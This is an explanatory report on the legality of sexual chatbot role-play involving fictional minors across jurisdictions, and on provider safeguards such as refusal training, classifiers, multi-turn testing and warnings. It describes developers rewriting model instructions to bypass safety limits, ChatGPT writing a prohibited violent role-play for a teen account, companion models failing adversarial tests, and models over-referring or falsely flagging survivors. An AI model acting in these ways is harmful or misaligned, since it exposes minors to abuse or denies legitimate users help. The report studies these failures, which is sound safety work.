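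If the company had written the character, the user might be guilty of encouraging an offence by the company, even if the company was not guilty. English courts have convicted people who ordered indecent photographs of children online of inciting the seller to supply them.

Section 127 of the Communications Act 2003 is a bigger risk for the user. It applies to anyone who sends an obscene, indecent, menacing or grossly offensive message over a public electronic communications network. "Obscene" has its ordinary meaning here, so prosecutors don't have to show that the message could corrupt anyone. They also don't have to show that anyone received it. The sender must have meant the message to be obscene, or have known that a reasonable member of the public would think it was. McGlynn and colleagues conclude that the offence should cover messages to a chatbot as well as shared cards.

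Their reading follows the wording of the section, but it would criminalise a great many people. The offence isn't limited to scenes involving minors, so it would also cover a rape scene between adult characters, and perhaps any explicit message to a companion app that a court considered indecent. A court would have good reason to interpret the section more narrowly. The maximum sentence is six months in prison, compared with five years under the 1959 Act.

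Companies are harder to convict than individuals. For most serious offences, prosecutors must prove a guilty mind, such as knowledge or intention, and a company has no mind. English courts have traditionally looked at what a person senior enough to be the company's "directing mind and will" knew and intended. If a founder writes and uploads an abusive character, the founder's state of mind counts as the company's. In a large company, the people who review characters are far below the board, and software may publish a character before anyone has read it. The directors may never learn that the character exists, in which case the company has no guilty mind.

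This rule, which predates the Crime and Policing Act 2026, means that a company can be safer from prosecution the less its leaders know about its catalogue. A company could still be guilty if its leaders designed the chatbot to produce illegal material, or if its chief executive made a public statement showing knowledge of it. It could also be an accessory to the card author's crime, or commit the section 127 offence by causing obscene messages to be sent, but prosecutors would again need to prove that a senior person had the required knowledge. McGlynn and colleagues considered treating the chatbot like an employee whose acts make the employer liable, but rejected the idea for the image offences because a chatbot can't know or intend anything and Parliament gave no sign of wanting such liability.

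### Germany and the EU directive

According to heise online, German law makes it a crime to possess images of child sexual abuse, whether real or AI-generated, but not to possess a purely written description. Distributing such a description or making it publicly available is a crime. The card's author would therefore commit an offence by publishing the card, but the user could keep a private chat without breaking the law on possession.

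The provider makes the card available to the public, so the people who run the platform could be liable as well. German criminal law punishes individuals, not companies, so prosecutors would have to find somebody responsible who knew about the card. Heise online notes that it is often unclear where the companies behind such platforms are based, which makes this difficult. The rule on possession doesn't settle whether a chatbot "distributes" a reply that it writes for one user.

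By June 2027 Germany must also implement the EU's 2024 directive on violence against women, which requires member states to criminalise creating and distributing sexual deepfakes. The offence covers images, videos and similar material that make a person appear, without their consent, to take part in sexual acts. Heise online considers it unclear whether Germany's new rules will cover purely fictional text characters. The directive doesn't seem to cover them, since they depict no real person whose consent would be needed, but Germany could go further than the directive requires.

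### The United States

American courts treat a written scene about an invented child as a question of obscenity. The First Amendment protects most sexual writing but not obscene writing, and in *Miller v. California* (1973) the Supreme Court set three conditions for calling a work obscene:

1. The average person, applying community standards, would find that the work as a whole appeals to a prurient interest, meaning a shameful or unhealthy interest in sex.
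2. The work depicts or describes sexual conduct, as defined by state law, in a patently offensive way.
3. The work as a whole lacks serious literary, artistic, political or scientific value.

The Supreme Court lets governments ban CSAM made with real children even if it isn't obscene, because making it involves abusing a child and circulating it harms that child again. In 1996 Congress extended the ban to images that only appeared to show a minor. The Supreme Court struck down this extension in *Ashcroft v. Free Speech Coalition* (2002). The government had argued that abusers could use such images to seduce children, and that the images would encourage paedophiles, help sustain the market for real CSAM and make real CSAM harder to prosecute. The Court rejected all four arguments. It found only a remote connection between the images and the abuse of real children.

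Congress responded in 2003 with a narrower law, section 1466A of the federal criminal code. It covers a "visual depiction of any kind" of a minor in sexually explicit conduct, including a drawing or computer-generated picture, even if the minor doesn't exist. The depiction usually has to be obscene. The law doesn't apply to a text-only role-play because text isn't a visual depiction. Prosecutors would have to use general obscenity laws, which prohibit sending or receiving obscene material by computer and running a business that sells it.

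Prosecutors have used obscenity laws against text before. In *United States v. Whorley* (2008), Whorley appealed against convictions that included sending or receiving 20 obscene emails, arguing that text alone could not be obscene. The federal appeals court for the Fourth Circuit upheld the convictions by two votes to one, with the judges divided over whether emails between adults about sex with children could be a crime. According to The Volokh Conspiracy's *Obscenity Conviction for Adult-to-Adult E-mail About Sex With Children*, the emails apparently weren't part of a plan to abuse a child or an attempt to seduce one. Whorley received 20 years in prison, but he had also been convicted over real CSAM and obscene cartoons.

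A Texas case involved the website most similar to a character platform. Thomas Alan Arthur ran a site with more than 25,000 erotic stories by several thousand authors, and many of the stories contained graphic rape, murder or child abuse. Some stories were free, but full access required a subscription. A jury convicted Arthur on nine counts. Five concerned stories written by other people, and three concerned drawings that authors used as profile pictures. The last was for running a business that sold obscene material, and the evidence for it included two of Arthur's own stories.

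In *United States of America versus Thomas Alan Arthur* (Higginson, 2022), the Fifth Circuit upheld eight of Arthur's convictions. The judges reviewed the stories and drawings themselves, as courts must in obscenity cases. They found that the stories described extreme sexual violence against children, had almost no plot, and lacked serious value. But they overturned the conviction for one simple drawing of a girl alone, which they did not find patently offensive. The trial court had sentenced Arthur to 480 months, including 240 for that drawing.

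Both sides agreed that none of the material was child pornography under federal law, which covers only visual depictions. The stories were criminal because they were obscene. A jury could convict the author of a character card on the same basis, but would first have to decide what counts as the work "as a whole". A card may be a few hundred words with no plot, while the chat that follows could be as long as a novel and have a fairly elaborate plot. If the card and the chat are separate works, the card could be obscene even if the chat is not.

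Arthur's case shows that an American court can punish a site's operator for text that its users wrote. But Arthur uploaded the stories himself after authors submitted them, so he could easily have known what they contained. A large platform that publishes cards automatically could plausibly deny knowing about a particular one. That denial would be harder for an operator whose menus offer child abuse as a category.

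The legal position of users who chat is less clear. In *Stanley v. Georgia* (1969), the Supreme Court held that a state can't punish someone merely for possessing obscene material at home. It later allowed states to punish home possession of CSAM made with real children. In August 2026 the federal appeals court for the Seventh Circuit had to decide which of these rules applied to AI-generated images of children who don't exist.

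Prosecutors allege that Steven Anderegg used Stable Diffusion, an image generator, to make hundreds of realistic sexual images of young children on his laptop, and that he sent some to a minor on Instagram. The court's opinion, published as LAW.co's *United States v. Steven Anderegg* (2026), upheld the dismissal of the charge of possessing the images at home. He still faces charges of producing and distributing them and of sending them to a minor. The judges reasoned that *Stanley* protects what people keep at home whatever the material shows, and that the government had mostly repeated the arguments it lost in 2002. Judge Lee, who wrote the opinion, was uneasy about applying such an old precedent to images that look real. In a separate opinion, Lee and one other judge said they would welcome guidance from the Supreme Court.

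The ruling concerned images, but text seems to have at least as strong a claim to protection. One of the government's main worries was that police can no longer tell a generated image from a photograph of a real child they need to find, and a written scene about an invented character doesn't create that problem.

Even so, the ruling may not help someone who uses a character platform. The judges noted that the right to possess obscene material at home does not include a right to send it across state lines or to have somebody supply it. Two users who write identical scenes could therefore have different defences. One who runs a downloaded model on a laptop is in much the same position as Anderegg was with his images, while one whose messages travel to and from a company's server is closer to Whorley, whom the Fourth Circuit held responsible for emails he sent and received.

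In Arthur's appeal, the government said that every user of his site, perhaps millions of people, could face a felony charge for possessing obscene material. That position is hard to reconcile with *Stanley*, at least for people who only kept the stories at home. Higginson treated the claim as a reason for judges to examine obscenity convictions with particular care.

### Canada and Australia

Canada's definition of CSAM includes text that encourages illegal sexual activity with a person under 18, and text whose dominant characteristic is the description of such activity for a sexual purpose. A character card written for sexual role-play with a 13-year-old would probably meet the second condition. The author would have a defence if the text had a legitimate purpose, such as art or education, and posed no undue risk of harm to minors.

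In *R v Sharpe* (2001), the Supreme Court of Canada upheld the ban on possession but made an exception for works that a person creates alone and keeps for personal use. The exception covers someone who writes an abusive story in a notebook, but probably not someone who writes it with a chatbot, since the model wrote half of it, another user may have written the character, and the provider keeps a copy. At Sharpe's retrial, the judge acquitted him over his stories, partly because they had artistic merit. Parliament later widened the definition of illegal writing and narrowed the defence. In 2020 a Quebec judge acquitted a horror novelist, Yvan Godbout, and held that part of the wider definition was unconstitutional, so the law on written fiction is less settled than the text of the code suggests.

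Australian federal law makes it a crime to access or share online any material that "describes" a person who is, or is implied to be, under 18 engaged in sexual activity, if reasonable people would find it offensive. In *McEwen v Simmons* (2008), the Supreme Court of New South Wales upheld a man's conviction for possessing sexual drawings of child characters from a television cartoon. The judge held that a fictional character could be a "person" under the law. The case was about drawings, but the definition also covers descriptions, so the same reasoning would apply to a written character. The card's author and the user who chats with the character would probably both be committing an offence.

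### The Alien Chat case

China has gone furthest in punishing providers. Its courts have imprisoned people who built a companion chatbot, in a case that was not about minors. Chinese law prohibits producing and distributing pornography for profit, whatever the characters' ages.

Two developers launched Alien Chat in 2023 as a companion app for young adults and connected it to overseas language models. Police arrested both in April 2024 after a user complained, and the app shut down. By then it had 116,000 registered users, 24,000 of whom had paid, according to The Star's *Jailed Chinese AI chatbot developers appeal in landmark pornography case* (2026). Investigators examined 12,495 chats from 150 randomly chosen paying users, and the authorities classed 3,618 of them (29 percent) as obscene.

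In September 2025 a Shanghai district court convicted the developers of producing obscene material for profit and sentenced one to four years in prison and the other to 18 months. *China's First AI Pornography Case Is Adjourned at Second-Instance Trial* (Zhang, 2026) describes the court's reasoning. The developers had written standing instructions that allowed explicit sexual content and freed the model from moral and legal limits, which the court took as evidence of intent. Their review process checked the characters' backgrounds but not the conversations between users and chatbots. The court held that Chinese rules on generative AI make a provider responsible as the producer of its model's output.

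The developers said they had changed the instructions to make conversations livelier and more emotional. Their lawyers also pointed out that users had steered chats towards sex, and that each chat was private. One defence lawyer wanted experiments to test whether the same instructions would always produce pornographic replies. The request was sensible because the instructions are only one influence on a reply. But the answer might not have helped much, because a developer can intend a result without being able to guarantee it.

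The alleged crime changed as the case progressed. Police detained one developer for producing obscene material, prosecutors later charged both with disseminating it, and the district court convicted them of producing it. That court accepted that private chats did not spread the material, but considered them seriously harmful. The Shanghai No. 1 Intermediate People's Court issued the final judgment on 3 December 2026. According to the Beijing News report *国内首起AI开发者涉黄获刑案二审宣判，罪名微调、刑期不变* (刘, 2026), the court convicted both developers of producing and disseminating obscene material for profit, and left their sentences unchanged.

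The press reports don't explain why the appeal court added dissemination. If sending a reply to one user counts as dissemination, almost every provider of a sexual chatbot in China would be guilty of both. The court may instead have been thinking of the app's public rankings of popular characters and its rewards for the people who wrote them, which the prosecution presented as ways of attracting users.

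A second Chinese case had a similar outcome. *“训练”AI模型输出淫秽图片牟利，开发者获刑* (2026), an article in the newspaper Legal Daily (法治日报), reports that a court in Yuyao, Zhejiang province, imprisoned six developers of a sexual chatbot for terms ranging from three years and one month to three years and ten months. They had rewritten a model's standing instructions to get past its safety limits and set up character cards that led users into sexual scenes. Users paid to chat and paid again for pictures, which the court counted. The service had generated more than 370,000 still images but earned only $24,000. The developers argued that users had chosen the characters and typed the requests. The court answered that users could only act within a system the developers had built and controlled.

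The judge in Yuyao, Zhu Zhanglin, nevertheless thought courts should treat closed conversations differently from material that spreads in public. Zhu also warned that counting items can exaggerate a crime's seriousness, because an AI model can produce thousands of them with little effort. The number of obscene items matters a great deal in Chinese sentencing, so a court that followed this advice might be more lenient with a service like Alien Chat.

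English law might not have protected Alien Chat's developers either, if their chats had been obscene under the 1959 Act. They ran a small operation and wrote the instructions themselves, so prosecutors could easily have identified a directing mind. The rule mainly protects companies where people far below senior management make such decisions.

### Who would be guilty

The table applies these laws to the invented case of the 13-year-old character. Most entries are predictions, since few courts have ruled on chatbot role-play.

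| Country | Card's author | User who chats in private | Provider |
|---|---|---|---|
| England and Wales | Probably guilty under the 1959 Act and section 127, on McGlynn and colleagues' reading | Possibly guilty under section 127; unlikely under the 1959 Act | Guilty only if a senior person had the required knowledge or intention |
| Germany | Guilty of distribution | Not guilty of possession | Individuals may be guilty if they knowingly make the card available |
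| United States | Guilty if the card is obscene under *Miller* | Unclear; better protected on a home computer than on a company's server | Guilty if it knowingly transmits or sells obscene text |
| Canada | Probably guilty | Probably guilty, unless a court extends the *Sharpe* exception | Possibly guilty, depending on what senior staff knew |
| Australia | Probably guilty | Probably guilty | Possibly guilty, depending on what it knew or disregarded |
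| China | Unclear; the reported cases targeted developers | Unlikely to face charges; Alien Chat's users gave evidence | Developers face prison, whatever the character's age |

### Whether private fictional text should be a crime

McGlynn and colleagues want the British government to review whether the criminal law should target abusive role-play directly, especially scenes of incest and child sexual abuse. They point out that possessing CSAM or extreme pornography is already a crime in England. The comparison with CSAM is weak when the images show a real child, because a ban on possession protects that child. But English law also forbids possessing certain drawings of invented children, and it seems inconsistent to punish someone for a crude drawing but not for months of detailed role-play about the same scene. Either banning the role-play or legalising the drawing would make the law consistent,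 so this argument only works for people who think the law on drawings is right.

A new offence could also be clearer than the current law. Section 127 may already cover private chats, including much harmless sexual conversation, and users cannot know whether the police will enforce it. If an offence were limited to sexual role-play with fictional minors, people would at least know what it prohibited, and it would not cover role-play between adult characters.

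The main objection is that the state would be punishing people for something close to thought. In *Stanley*, the Supreme Court refused to let Georgia decide what a man could read or watch alone at home, even to protect his mind from obscenity. A private role-play is arguably closer to a daydream than a film is, since the user makes up much of it. But it differs somewhat from a private diary, because a company's software writes the replies and often stores them, usually for money. That gives the state a better reason to regulate the company than to imprison the user.

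There is so far no good evidence that such role-play leads to abuse, which would strengthen the case for a ban. In Anderegg's case, the Seventh Circuit reviewed research on CSAM and sexual fantasies and found it inconclusive. The Supreme Court left open the possibility that a "significantly stronger, more direct connection" to child abuse could justify a ban on virtual images. Other countries set a lower standard. A legislature might reasonably act on a plausible risk to children without waiting for proof, but it would still have to decide how many people it was willing to punish on that basis.

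A ban could also criminalize survivors who write about their own abuse, novelists who describe the abuse of children, and investigators who pose as children to test chatbots. Legislators could exempt them, but somebody would then have to judge each text by its purpose and context. In Arthur's case, federal judges examined five stories by other authors and three drawings, and disagreed with the jury about one of the drawings. No court could give that much attention to the chats on a platform with millions of users.

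The Alien Chat case suggests how many people such a ban might affect. Of the 150 paying users in the sample, 141 had at least one chat that the authorities considered obscene. If the sample was representative and taking part had been a crime, about 22,600 of the app's 24,000 paying users would have been offenders. The police arrested the two developers instead, and all the chats stopped.

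## Filters, refusals and interruptions

Closing a service stops every conversation on it, harmless or not. A provider that wants to prevent only certain scenes can write rules, train its model to refuse, run filters on messages and character cards, break up long conversations, and warn or suspend users.

### What the rules prohibit

Providers' published rules are strictest about fictional minors. OpenAI's *Combating online child sexual exploitation & abuse* (2025) prohibits sexual and violent role-play involving minors on all of the company's services. The rules also cover written fiction. Some users had tried to get OpenAI's models to write stories in which minors suffer sexual abuse, and the company bans accounts that do this. Developers who build products on OpenAI's models must follow the same rules, and the company bans those who fail to deal with users who repeatedly try to generate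 CSAM.

A stricter rule bars the model from taking part in first-person sexual or violent role-play with users under 18, "even if it is non-graphic and non-explicit".

Character.AI bans sexual material involving minors too, but providers differ over scenes between adults. xAI's instructions to Grok allow a role-played rape. Character.AI's rules prohibit one if it is explicit enough to count as pornography. It is less clear whether OpenAI's principles allow it, because they ban gratuitous abuse except when the user requests it.

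Providers also need a separate rule for users who agreed to a permitted scene and now want it to end, because content rules only describe what a scene may contain.

### Training a model to refuse

A developer can train a model to follow such rules by rewarding refusals, if the reward outweighs users' preference for replies that continue the role-play. In August 2026 OpenAI said it had trained GPT-5.6 Sol, a model used in ChatGPT, to avoid romantic role-play with under-18s and had added protections outside the model, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI drops ChatGPT text chat limits for free users* (2026).

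On 18 August OpenAI launched ChatGPT for Teens, a set of instructions, filters and settings rather than a separate model. ChatGPT applies them to accounts that appear to belong to 13- to 17-year-olds. Common Sense Media had been testing ChatGPT on teenage accounts since July, so it ran the same prompts again after the launch. Its report, *ChatGPT for Teens*, gives the results of more than 4,000 prompts, about half from before the launch and half from after.

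ChatGPT refused every request for romantic or sexual role-play, before and after the launch. This is a much better result than testers got from Character.AI or Meta's chatbots in 2025. But the test used a fixed set of prompts, so it doesn't show what would happen if a long, innocent story gradually turned sexual.

When a tester asked to role-play a father and daughter caught in a shooting at a carnival, ChatGPT promised to keep the violence non-graphic and then wrote the scene in the father's voice. This broke OpenAI's rule on violent role-play, though many people would see no harm in the story.

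OpenAI's training methods may explain the lapse. The company tests its models for "safe completions", replies that help as far as the rules allow instead of refusing. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026) and *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) both have sections on safe completions for users under 18. A toned-down shooting scene is a natural safe completion for an adult, but the rule required a refusal for a 13-year-old. A model that has learned to give partial help may do so even when the rules require it to refuse.

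ChatGPT also missed romance that a message only implied. It turned down a tester who wanted to kiss it, but when another asked whether it was cheating on them, it answered as a partner would. The question assumed a relationship without making a romantic or sexual request.

Common Sense Media rated ChatGPT for Teens an unacceptable risk for under-18s. Its reasons included missing parental alerts, weak responses to mental health crises, and responses that sounded like a friend's, and had little to do with sexual content. Robbie Torney, who runs its AI programmes, told Harrison Dupré (2026), in *OpenAI's "ChatGPT for Teens" Is an "Unsafe" Mess, Testing Finds*, that the new version didn't behave very differently from the old one. The protections also didn't reach teenagers who had registered as adults. Testers sent about 1,000 prompts over seven days from accounts registered to 19-year-olds,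 and ChatGPT never switched the accounts to the teenage version, even when testers said they were 13.

### Filters and false alarms

A model trained to refuse will sometimes fail to do so, so many providers also run classifiers, separate models that label messages. A text classifier typically scores each message or conversation, and the provider sets the threshold at which the software blocks the message or alerts a reviewer. A lower threshold catches more prohibited scenes but also flags more permitted ones.

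Because most conversations are permitted, even a low false-alarm rate can produce more false alarms than correct flags. Suppose a platform hosts 1,000,000 chats, of which 1,000 break its rules, and its filter detects 95 percent of the prohibited chats and wrongly flags 1 percent of the rest. The filter catches 950 prohibited chats and misses 50, but it also flags 9,990 of the 999,000 permitted chats. Only about 9 percent of its 10,940 flags are correct.

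In general:

share of flags that are right = d × p / [d × p + f × (1 − p)]

Here d is the detection rate, f is the false-alarm rate, and p is the proportion of prohibited chats. For a given filter, the result depends heavily on p.

| Prohibited chats per million | Correctly flagged | Wrongly flagged | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 950 | 9,990 | 9% |
| 10,000 | 9,500 | 9,900 | 49% |
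| 100,000 | 95,000 | 9,000 | 91% |

The filter is most reliable on sites where prohibited scenes are common, but the operators of those sites often don't want one. A general assistant or a large character platform is probably closer to the first row.

Human reviewers can remove many of the false alarms. OpenAI says its experts look at a conversation only after a classifier has flagged possible abuse. In the first row, reviewers who spent five minutes on each flagged chat would need about 900 hours and would read nearly 10,000 private conversations that broke no rule. A second automatic filter would be cheaper but would probably repeat some of the first one's mistakes.

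Images are easier to screen than text. Companies can use hash matching, which compares a picture with digital fingerprints of known CSAM, and a classifier to detect new images. Neither tool can judge a newly written scene. OpenAI's *Build with child safety in mind*, a guide for outside developers, recommends several such tools, including one from the non-profit Thorn that also looks for signs of exploitation in text.

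In November 2026 OpenAI released a new image classifier that is free to organisations it has vetted. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Releases Free CSAM Detection Tool and ChatGPT Warnings* (2026), OpenAI estimated that the classifier would flag 48 percent fewer uploaded images than its existing tool while finding about as many abusive ones. A flagged image would therefore be almost twice as likely to be abusive. SafetyKit, one of the companies that tested the classifier, found that it detected 90 percent of cases in which drawings or animations sexualised children. Character platforms could use it to check the portraits that advertise their characters, but not to check conversations.

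Flags meant different things at two other companies. Reviewers at fal confirmed 72 percent of the classifier's high-confidence flags as previously unknown CSAM, while one in four flagged cases at invideo AI led to a ban. These figures measure different outcomes, and the companies' users presumably upload different kinds of images, so other platforms can't use either figure to predict their own results.

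Tech Policy Press' *Why AI Model Cards Are an Urgent Necessity for Child Safety* argues that suppliers of child-safety tools publish less about how well their products work than other AI developers do, partly because there are so few suppliers that none has to compete on openness. OpenAI (2026) did publish a model card for its classifier, with sections on precision and known limitations. Without precision figures for a text filter, outsiders can't tell what share of its flags are correct.

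### Scenes that build up over many turns

A filter that reads one message at a time will often miss what a scene is about. A character's school year may come up in the first message, the adult's job in the tenth and a locked door in the thirtieth, and none of these messages is objectionable by itself. The character's age may never be stated. Reading the whole conversation along with the character card would help, but it takes more computation with every turn, and a longer text contains more innocent details that the classifier could wrongly flag.

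The most detailed test of how companions behave over several turns is by Liao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *CompanionSafe*. They used a list of 13 kinds of harmful behaviour from earlier research on companion chatbots:

- sexual misconduct
- antisocial behaviour
- physical aggression
- disregard for the user
- control
- manipulation
- infidelity
- false information
- verbal abuse
- hate speech
- substance abuse
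- self-harm and suicide
- privacy violations

For each kind, the team created 100 situations, each with an invented user, a companion suited to that user, and a scenario designed to bring out the behaviour. Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash played the user and pushed for the harmful reply. Ten other setups, each with a different language model, played the companion and were not told what the test was about. The team ran every situation separately with one, three, five and seven companion replies. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 then judged whether the companion had shown the harmful behaviour, and its verdicts closely matched those of human annotators on a sample of 390 conversations.

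| Replies by the companion | Average of ten models | GPT-5.6 Luna (lowest overall) | Qwen3-32B (highest overall) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9.8% | 1.2% | 23.0% |
| 3 | 19.7% | 3.5% | 40.5% |
| 5 | 25.1% | 5.1% | 51.3% |
| 7 | 28.1% | 5.4% | 57.9% |

The failure rate nearly tripled, from 9.8 percent with one reply to 28 percent with seven. Longer conversations give a model more chances to fail, so the increase doesn't necessarily mean that the models became more likely to fail on each reply. If each reply had an independent 9.8 percent chance of failing, about 51 percent of the seven-reply conversations would have contained a failure, well above the actual 28 percent. In 84 percent of the seven-reply conversations that failed, the first reply was fine, so a developer who tests only first replies will miss most of these failures.

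The percentages are a poor guide to ordinary use because the simulated user was trying to cause a failure. They also depend on which model plays that user. In a test with fewer situations and three companion models, the failure rate was 18.7 percent when Gemini 3.8 Flash played the user and 5.1 percent when GPT-4o mini did.

They also don't measure simulated abuse. The category of sexual misconduct combines unwanted advances, persistence after a request to stop, sexual conversations involving minors, and explicit or exploitative material, so a companion could fail for writing consensual erotica as well as for ignoring a refusal. The definition of physical aggression includes simulating violence, so an ordinary fight scene might also count as a failure. The team wrote its character cards to meet the invented users' need for company, whereas the cards on Chub AI that worry investigators describe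 abuse from the start.

Liao and colleagues used the failures to train a filter, CompanionGuard. They trained it to distinguish each failed conversation up to and including the first harmful reply from the same conversation ending just before that reply. This should help it detect when a role-play becomes harmful. On their own test examples, it wrongly flagged 27 percent of the safe ones, compared with 46 percent when they trained it on whole conversations. Its overall scores imply that it caught about 74 percent of the harmful ones.

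Those safe examples were unusually hard to classify because most stopped just short of a harmful reply. The team also tested the filter on 1,391 real companion conversations from another dataset. Its scores there imply that it flagged only about 8 percent of the safe conversations but found just 32 percent of the harmful ones. At those rates, in the earlier example of a million chats, it would find 317 of the 1,000 prohibited chats and wrongly flag about 83,000 others, so fewer than one flag in 250 would be correct.

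CompanionGuard did better than the other filters in the study at sorting harms into the 13 categories, but not at detecting sexual misconduct. There it scored 64 out of 100 on F1, which combines how many cases a filter finds with how often its flags are right. Claude Sonnet 5 scored 76 without special training, but the comparison favors Claude because it also supplied the labels that counted as correct.

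### Screening characters before anyone uses them

A card is easier to check than a conversation because it is short, it exists before the first chat, and reading a published card doesn't invade anyone's privacy. But at a minute each, reading the 5.76 million Character.AI descriptions that Kieserman and colleagues collected would take 96,000 hours, or a year of full-time work for about 48 people.

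A platform could start by checking the characters people use most. One person could read the 1,468 popular descriptions in the same study in about three working days. This check would miss obscure characters, but the platform would have little excuse for missing one that thousands of people had already chatted with.

Platforms also have to screen for copies of deleted characters. They can block exact copies automatically, but an edited copy no longer matches the original file. A classifier that compares the meaning of character descriptions would catch more edited copies, but it would also flag innocent characters with similar backgrounds, such as a survivor in a novel about abuse.

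Screening characters can't replace checking conversations, because a bland character can end up in any kind of scene. Alien Chat's developers, for example, reviewed only the characters. The two checks work better together, because a message filter that also receives the character card can take into account that the "student" in the conversation is 13.

### When a refusal is part of the story

A user who really wants to stop may write exactly what their character would have said, so no classifier can reliably tell the two apart from the words alone. The provider needs another source of information.

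When a user's character refuses, the chatbot could step out of the story, ask whether the user wants to continue, and wait for an answer. This would annoy people who had planned the scene, particularly if it happened every few messages. A chatbot could also let the user choose a safe word beforehand, but the model would have to recognise the word inside a long fictional text, and a distressed user would have to remember it.

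A stop button outside the conversation would be more dependable, because the provider's software could end the scene without relying on the model to interpret the request or comply with it. The software should also remove the scene from the text the model receives afterwards, or the next reply may continue the story.

Continuing when the user really wants to stop is a worse mistake than pausing when the user is only acting. An unnecessary pause takes a few seconds, but a chatbot that continues commits the abuse that a safeguard is supposed to prevent. A provider should therefore accept many unnecessary pauses. A button alone isn't enough, because some people will type their objection instead, and a child may not know that the button exists.

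### Voice

A filter written for text may not work in a voice call, which seems to have happened on Character.AI. Some services turn the user's speech into text, generate a written reply and read it aloud, so the provider can run its text filter on both the user's words and the reply. Others use a model that processes sound directly, so the provider needs a transcript or an audio classifier. Software can hold back a written reply for a second while checking it, but that pause is obvious in a spoken conversation, and a provider may be tempted to play the reply before the check is finished.

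OpenAI's *Keeping users safe in the age of AI* (2025) says that the company's classifiers assess text, images and audio in real time. Common Sense Media did not test ChatGPT's voice mode, so ChatGPT's good result on sexual role-play applies only to typed conversations.

### Breaks in long conversations

Providers can also limit how long a scene lasts or remind users to take a break. OpenAI promised break reminders in ChatGPT for Teens. In nearly 2,000 prompts, Common Sense Media's testers saw only two reminders, both in conversations of more than 150 messages. They saw none in three-hour sessions of almost 400 prompts spread over several chats, so the reminders seem to depend on the length of a single chat rather than how long a teenager has been using the app.

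A break after 150 messages would do little to prevent prohibited scenes. In the CompanionSafe tests, more than half of the seven-reply conversations that failed did so by the third reply. Time limits make more sense as a protection against dependence.

Deng and colleagues argue that any fixed safeguard will suit some users badly. Participants in their study talked to role-play companions for a week and then stopped for a week, while the researchers tracked their moods and 17,305 pairs of messages. The researchers sorted participants into four groups by how depressed, lonely and socially anxious they were at the start. The healthiest group stayed fairly stable. The other three groups felt better while chatting, but their moods fluctuated more afterwards, and some became more depressed. When risky content appeared in their conversations, and how long it lasted, also varied more.

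If risk appears at unpredictable times, checking every fiftieth message will miss much of it. Deng and colleagues recommend safeguards that adapt during the conversation, protection for vulnerable users from sign-up, and safety tests of the model in the form users encounter. The study can't show that the companions caused the changes in mood. It also excluded people with serious mental health conditions, who might be at greater risk.

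To follow the recommendation and protect vulnerable users from the start, a company would have to find out who is depressed or lonely. A company that profits from users' attachment could use the same information to keep those people talking, so the recommendation needs strict limits on how else the company may use it.

### Warnings and suspensions

A warning screen comes from the company and interrupts the story, whereas most refusals in role-play come from the character or the model. OpenAI's *Strengthening the fight against online child sexual abuse* announced such screens for ChatGPT on 16 November 2026, along with an image classifier. The screens appear when someone seeks material that sexualises children, according to Technopolis News' *OpenAI launches CSAM detection tools and ChatGPT warnings* (2026).

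The screen explains the consequences and tells the user where to get help. OpenAI then removes the conversation and suspends the user's access to ChatGPT for 24 hours, though specialist support stays available. Repeated violations can lead to longer suspensions, a closed account or a report to the authorities.

This looks milder than the policy OpenAI described in September 2025, which was to ban anyone who tried to generate CSAM and report them to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC), an American non-profit that collects such reports. The two policies may cover different cases, with an immediate ban for clear attempts to produce CSAM and a warning for less certain ones. Runway, which makes a video generator, takes the harsher approach in *Our Approach to Child Safety*, permanently banning users for any violation of its rule against sexualising children.

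One advantage of a graduated response is that some people who ask for such a scene may be worried about their own desires, and they are more likely to accept help if a screen offers it than if their account is closed. OpenAI took advice from the Lucy Faithfull Foundation, a charity that works to prevent child sexual abuse, and from two academics who had evaluated a trial of deterrent messages. That is a reasonable basis for trying the idea, but a message that deters someone from looking for images may not have the same effect on someone halfway through a story.

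The other advantage is that a mistake does less damage. If a platform automatically banned everyone its filter flagged, and each of the million chats in the example came from a different person, 9,990 people would wrongly lose their accounts. A day's suspension is easier to put right. Mistakes could still spread through Lantern, a programme OpenAI has begun taking part in, where technology companies exchange signals about child sexual exploitation. This exchange may stop an abuser from moving to another service, but a false accusation could also follow an innocent user.

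### Who pays for the false alarms

When a filter screens for sex, children and coercion, its false alarms will tend to mostly affect people who have legitimate reasons to write about those subjects.

A survivor who describes being abused at 12 may use many of the same words as someone inventing a scene for pleasure. If the filter mistakes the disclosure for fiction, the survivor sees a warning about seeking abusive material, loses the conversation and can't use the service for a day. If they had never told anyone before, that could be a strong reason not to try again. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have jointly commissioned guidance on how AI systems should respond when someone discloses child sexual abuse.

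Novelists can lose chapters to filters. Teachers and parents who ask how to explain grooming to a child need details that a cautious model may withhold, and teenagers who ask about sex or puberty may get a refusal when they need an answer. Common Sense Media found ChatGPT's advice to teenagers about puberty generally appropriate for their age, so a model can refuse sexual role-play and still talk about bodies. Liao and colleagues likewise exclude educational and clinical discussion from their definition of sexual misconduct.

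Too many warnings also weaken the ones that matter. In Common Sense Media's tests, clinicians judged that none of 30 questions about attention deficit hyperactivity disorder needed a referral to outside help, but ChatGPT made referrals for 27 of them. The testers worried that a teenager who keeps seeing such referrals will stop reading them.

Companies could reduce the harm from false alarms by letting users appeal, keeping a flagged conversation until the appeal is over, and requiring stronger evidence to suspend a user than to offer help. They could also publish the number of false alarms. Testing safeguards is harder for CSAM than for most other content because, as OpenAI points out, American law forbids developers to create even simulated CSAM for the tests.

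### Services without filters

These measures work only if the provider wants to use them. Chub AI's operator allows abusive role-play between adult characters, so better detection would not stop it. A company that supplies the underlying model can object, as OpenAI's rules allow it to, but the operator can then switch to a model that anyone may download.

When a user runs an open-weight model on their own computer, there is no provider to suspend their account. The user supplies the character card, writes the standing instructions and decides whether to use a filter. The model's training still affects what it will write. For example, the open-weight model MiMo V2.6 Pro failed in only 7 percent of the CompanionSafe conversations on average, far fewer than several commercial models. But anyone with the weights and some skill can train the model to stop refusing and share the modified version.

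A developer can therefore influence such a model only before release. OpenAI removes CSAM and other sexually exploitative material about children from its training data so that its models don't learn to produce it. This may work fairly well for photographs but is less likely to work for stories, because a capable model can combine what it has learned about sex with what it has learned about children. A developer can't remove either subject from the training data without making the model useless for many other purposes.

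## Adults-only access and age checks

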